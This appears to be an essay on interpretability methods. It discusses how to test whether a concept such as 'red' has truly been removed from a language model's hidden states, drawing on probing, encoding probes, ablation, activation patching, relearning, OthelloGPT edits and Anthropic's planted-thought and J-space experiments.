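*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers made a model hold a concept at earlier tokens until it needed it. They added a vector associated with a word such as "lightning" to the hidden states of the user's message, which mentioned that someone might have planted a thought in the model. The model reported the planted concept in most trials, but "lightning" appeared in its reply only where it had to name the thought. The researchers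 measured the model's output rather than probing every token in between, so we don't know how readable the concept was at those tokens.

Baldwin's experiments with OthelloGPT show that a model can undo an edit at one token, even when the edit replaces every hidden dimension, including any duplicate. Baldwin used the inverse of a linear board probe to build a complete 512-number hidden state from the board of a different game, then overwrote the original state with it. Across about 28,000 such edits, those at layers 4 and 5 gave the cleanest results. When Baldwin edited earlier layers, the board mostly reverted to the true one, presumably because later attention heads could still read the original moves at other tokens.

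Switching whose turn it was had a slower effect. The board that the probes read changed over the next few layers, as the model recomputed it to match the new turn, with some mistakes. So a hidden state can lack a concept and still contain everything needed to compute it. This also happened in the astronomy model, where one layer rebuilt the galaxy measure after LEACE had erased it.

Showing that red has left the remaining dimensions throughout the model requires probing those dimensions at every later layer and at every token where the model might use red. With that many probes, a few will beat chance by luck, so it is best to confirm any success on new examples.

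### When another concept explains the score

Probes can also find features that were absent from a model's training data. Baldwin trained a second OthelloGPT on games in which each simulated player preferred one corner of the board and chose its favourite legal move 80% of the time. A linear probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on the original model, which had not been trained on such games.

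A model is very unlikely to have learned to represent a kind of player that wasn't in its training data. The probe probably relied on information about the board instead, since a player who prefers the top left tends to leave more discs there. Baldwin takes the gap between 93% and 99% as a hint that the second model represents the preference directly, but this is weak evidence because that model had also trained on biased games and may just have represented their boards better.

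The intervention results were also unclear. Adding the probe's direction could change the model's most likely move, but the original top move stayed more likely than other legal moves. It also changed the board state that the probes decoded, although this recovered in later layers. Either the model or the probe had not separated the player from the board.

For red, the confounding concept might be brightness. Suppose red and bright tokens coincide 90% of the time and the remaining dimensions contain only brightness. A remainder probe for red is then right 90% of the time, even though training has moved everything specific to red. One remedy is to probe only among equally bright colours, if there are enough of them.

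### Predicting the hidden state from the concept

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, handle correlated concepts by reversing the prediction. Their *encoding probe* uses ridge regression to predict the hidden state from a list of concepts. To measure what one concept contributes beyond the others, they refit the regression without it and see how much the share of unexplained variance (1 − R²) rises.

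In the brightness example, let red and brightness each be 1 or −1, and let the remainder equal brightness. Red and brightness match in 90% of cases and differ in 10%, so their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Predicting the remainder from both concepts leaves no unexplained variance. Leaving out red doesn't change this, so red's contribution is zero, but leaving out brightness raises the unexplained share to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The encoding probe therefore correctly attributes the information to brightness, whereas an ordinary probe would predict red with 90% accuracy.

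Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT and to wav2vec2, a model that turns recorded speech into hidden states. In every layer of wav2vec2, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to the reconstruction of the hidden states. Yet at the best layer for each task, an ordinary linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%. The higher probe accuracy for speakers therefore does not show that the model mainly represents speakers.

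The two kinds of probe differed most after fine-tuning. In a version of the model trained to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from the top layers well above the baseline, but those sounds explained almost none of the layers' variance. When the speaker's identity was left out, the unexplained share of the variance was close to 1.

They also tested whether a probe for grammar merely recognizes words. Leaving out grammatical features made BERT's hidden states harder to predict even with word embeddings still in the regression, so the grammatical features carry some information that the embeddings don't. I'm less sure that this information is grammar in the usual sense, because their grammatical features include a word's position and the length of the sentence, which no embedding of a single word could supply.

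An encoding probe fitted to the remaining dimensions would be a good way to check whether "red" there is only brightness. But it measures how much variance a concept explains, so it can't replace the remainder probe. In the earlier example of a perfect but faint copy, 0.1y, among 62 noisy dimensions, red explains only 0.016% of the variance, yet an ordinary probe with enough examples recovers it perfectly. A deletion that missed this copy would still have failed to remove red.

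Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational, so a concept may explain much of the variance without affecting the model's output. The ranking also depends on how many numbers represent each concept in the regression.

### Readable but unused

Dimension 2 could be an exact copy of dimension 1 that every later layer gives zero weight. A probe could then read red from either dimension, but zeroing dimension 1 would remove red from everything the model does afterwards. The copy would matter to someone trying to extract information from the hidden states, but wouldn't affect steering.

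*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) showed that networks encode properties they don't need. In models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, probes could read grammatical properties that the task didn't require. Pretrained word embeddings were a large part of the reason. In synthetic tasks, the models encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were only random noise in the data.

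In the same year, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, using iterative nullspace projection to remove properties from BERT. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property affected BERT's ability to predict words.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' projection counts suggest that this method can leave very little of BERT's hidden state, which makes this result harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues compared their deletions with removing the same number of random directions, but that control is little use when almost nothing remains either way. Mean Projection or LEACE gives a fairer test because it deletes far less.

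Networks can also compensate for a deletion, which masks its effect. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers in a language model and found that another layer then made up for part of the loss. This *self-repair* also occurred in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to cause it. Some late layers also normally lower the probability of the model's most likely next word, which is another way the output can stay stable.

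If zeroing dimension 1 doesn't change the output, the model may still have been using it. The model might have used a second copy instead, or a later layer might have compensated for the loss. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that language models recall facts through several paths, made up mostly of neurons for related concepts.

### A small component that drives what the model reports

The Anthropic researchers who planted "lightning" also split concepts into a part that a language model uses to name them and a larger part that it barely uses for this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in its vocabulary, they calculated a direction at every layer that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged across a thousand prompts so that the directions wouldn't depend on one context.

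Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers call the part of a hidden state that a small number of these directions can reproduce its *J-space* component. The name comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives they used. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the component's role to that of the thoughts people can describe and reason with, as opposed to the brain activity that controls posture.

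The vector for a concept was the hidden state just before the model's answer to "Tell me about" that concept, minus the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space component, an approximation of this vector using 16 word directions, held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

They tested both parts by asking the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its chosen sport with the vector for another sport. They counted a swap as successful if the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers.

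| What they swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Word directions themselves | 88% |
| J-space components | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |

The small success rate from swapping the remainder also seems to have depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their original levels at every token and layer, the swap had no effect. Later layers had apparently been using the remainder to reconstruct the concept in the J-space.

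The contrast is partly due to the researchers choosing the word directions for their effect on what the model says, which made the remainder likely to do worse. They also scaled every change to the same size, although the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space component in the original vector. The swap rates of 59% and 5% therefore don't show how much each part contributes in normal use. But in the experiment with planted thoughts, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. I find this and the result with fixed J-space values more convincing than the swap rates alone.

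For the remainder test, this is close to a worst case. Nearly all of the difference between one concept's hidden state and the average lies in the remainder, so a linear probe could very probably read the concept there. It would be a mistake to infer that the model can use that part just as well to name the concept. (The J-space isn't a fixed set of dimensions, because the active word directions change from one hidden state to the next, so nobody can simply zero it as they would dimension 1.)

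The model can also use the remainder. In another experiment, it continued a story in the past tense although "past" never appeared among the strongest word directions. When the researchers asked it directly when the events took place, "past" appeared among those directions while the model was reading the same text. The model used the tense in both cases, but represented it in a form it could name only when the question called for it. Any claim that a model does or doesn't use a copy should therefore specify the task.

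### The same direction at different strengths

A direction that a model uses may not behave linearly. Hewitt argues against relying on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents high-level concepts as directions. He disputes two parts of it: that adding two concepts' directions combines the concepts, and that moving further along a direction strengthens its concept. He found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task, which contradicts the first part. His vector that steers towards four tasks at four strengths contradicts the second.

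Such behaviour is easy to build from ordinary units. If α is the distance moved along a direction, then

$$\text{relu}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\text{relu}(\alpha - 2) + \text{relu}(\alpha - 3)$$

is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2 and is zero again from α = 3. Three units can therefore respond to a direction only within a certain range, and other units can respond to it in a different range. Nothing forces a network to treat a larger value as more of the same.

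The best reply is probably that Hewitt's vectors aren't natural, because he trained them specifically to have these effects. The average difference between two groups of hidden states at least describes something the network produces. Hewitt counters that averages in many dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better. He asks anyone who finds the distinction critical to define it.

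We could call a change natural only if it keeps the hidden state within the range found on ordinary text. To test whether all four strengths meet this definition, we could measure how far ordinary states vary along Hewitt's vector. If all four fell within that range, I think the objection would be much weaker. If three of them were far outside it, people could still trust small changes along a direction.

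Even then, Hewitt's results would not show that every direction behaves strangely. He grants that some may be truly linear, and that linear probes and steering often work well. His experiments also changed hidden states rather than reading them. If a remainder probe scores 97.7% on new examples, the information is readable whether or not the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis matters when someone treats a chance score as proof that the information is absent, or assumes that doubling h₁ will make a colour twice as red.

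### What interventions add to a probe

*Ablation* can show whether a behaviour depends on a copy. Zeroing dimensions 2 to 64 would destroy nearly everything the colour transformer knows about colours, so the useful comparison is to zero dimension 1, erase only red from the remainder with LEACE, and then do both. If the model has to solve sums with red, we would expect the following results:

| Deletion | Model uses only dimension 1 | Model uses only the remainder | Model can use either |
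|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | fails | works | works |
| Red in the remainder | works | fails | works |
| Both | fails | fails | fails |

If a model still works after both deletions, it must be getting the information about red from a nonlinear code, another token or another layer. Ablation can't reveal copies that the model doesn't use. Self-repair can also make a model that normally uses one copy look as if it had always been able to use either.

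Failure after a deletion is also ambiguous, because the deletion can put the network into a state that did not occur in training. Zero is a normal value for h₁ in an anchored model, where most colours have an h₁ close to zero, but it may be unusual for a dimension in another network. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest replacing deleted components with optimized constants instead of zeros.

*Activation patching* replaces part of a hidden state with the same part from another input. One could run the colour transformer on "red + blue =" and "green + blue =", then copy dimensions 2 to 64 of the hidden state for "green" into the hidden state for "red". The patched state has red in dimension 1 and green in the others. If the model answers "purple", it uses dimension 1, and if it answers with the mixture of green and blue, it uses the others. Ablation can't show which copy the model uses when either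 is enough to produce the right answer.

The patched state is also artificial. If h₁ is 0.9 and the other numbers have a length of 1, the whole state has a length of 1.35 and needs rescaling. An answer that fits neither colour would tell us little. Patching doesn't show whether its effect passes through another part of the network, so Anthropic's researchers held the J-space values fixed.

Edits along a probe's direction need to be checked for unintended changes. When Baldwin used such an edit to flip the disc on square A1 of the Othello board, the disc on B2 also flipped in the model's representation, and the model wrongly gave a low probability to a legal move. Its output fit the board it now represented, but not the intended one. The change in behaviour showed that the model used something along that direction, but only probing B2 again revealed that the edit had flipped that disc too.

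*Relearning* can detect knowledge that every probe and patch has missed, because training can use knowledge stored in any code, at any token or layer. But it doesn't show where the knowledge survived, so it can't distinguish a duplicate in the remaining dimensions from one in a later layer.

A model can also relearn something quickly without having retained it. After losing red, the colour transformer could still mix the other 215 colours, and might need only a few sums to learn where red belongs among them. The right comparison is with a transformer that has never seen red and trains on the same sums. If the original model learns no faster than this one, there is no reason to think it kept anything about red.
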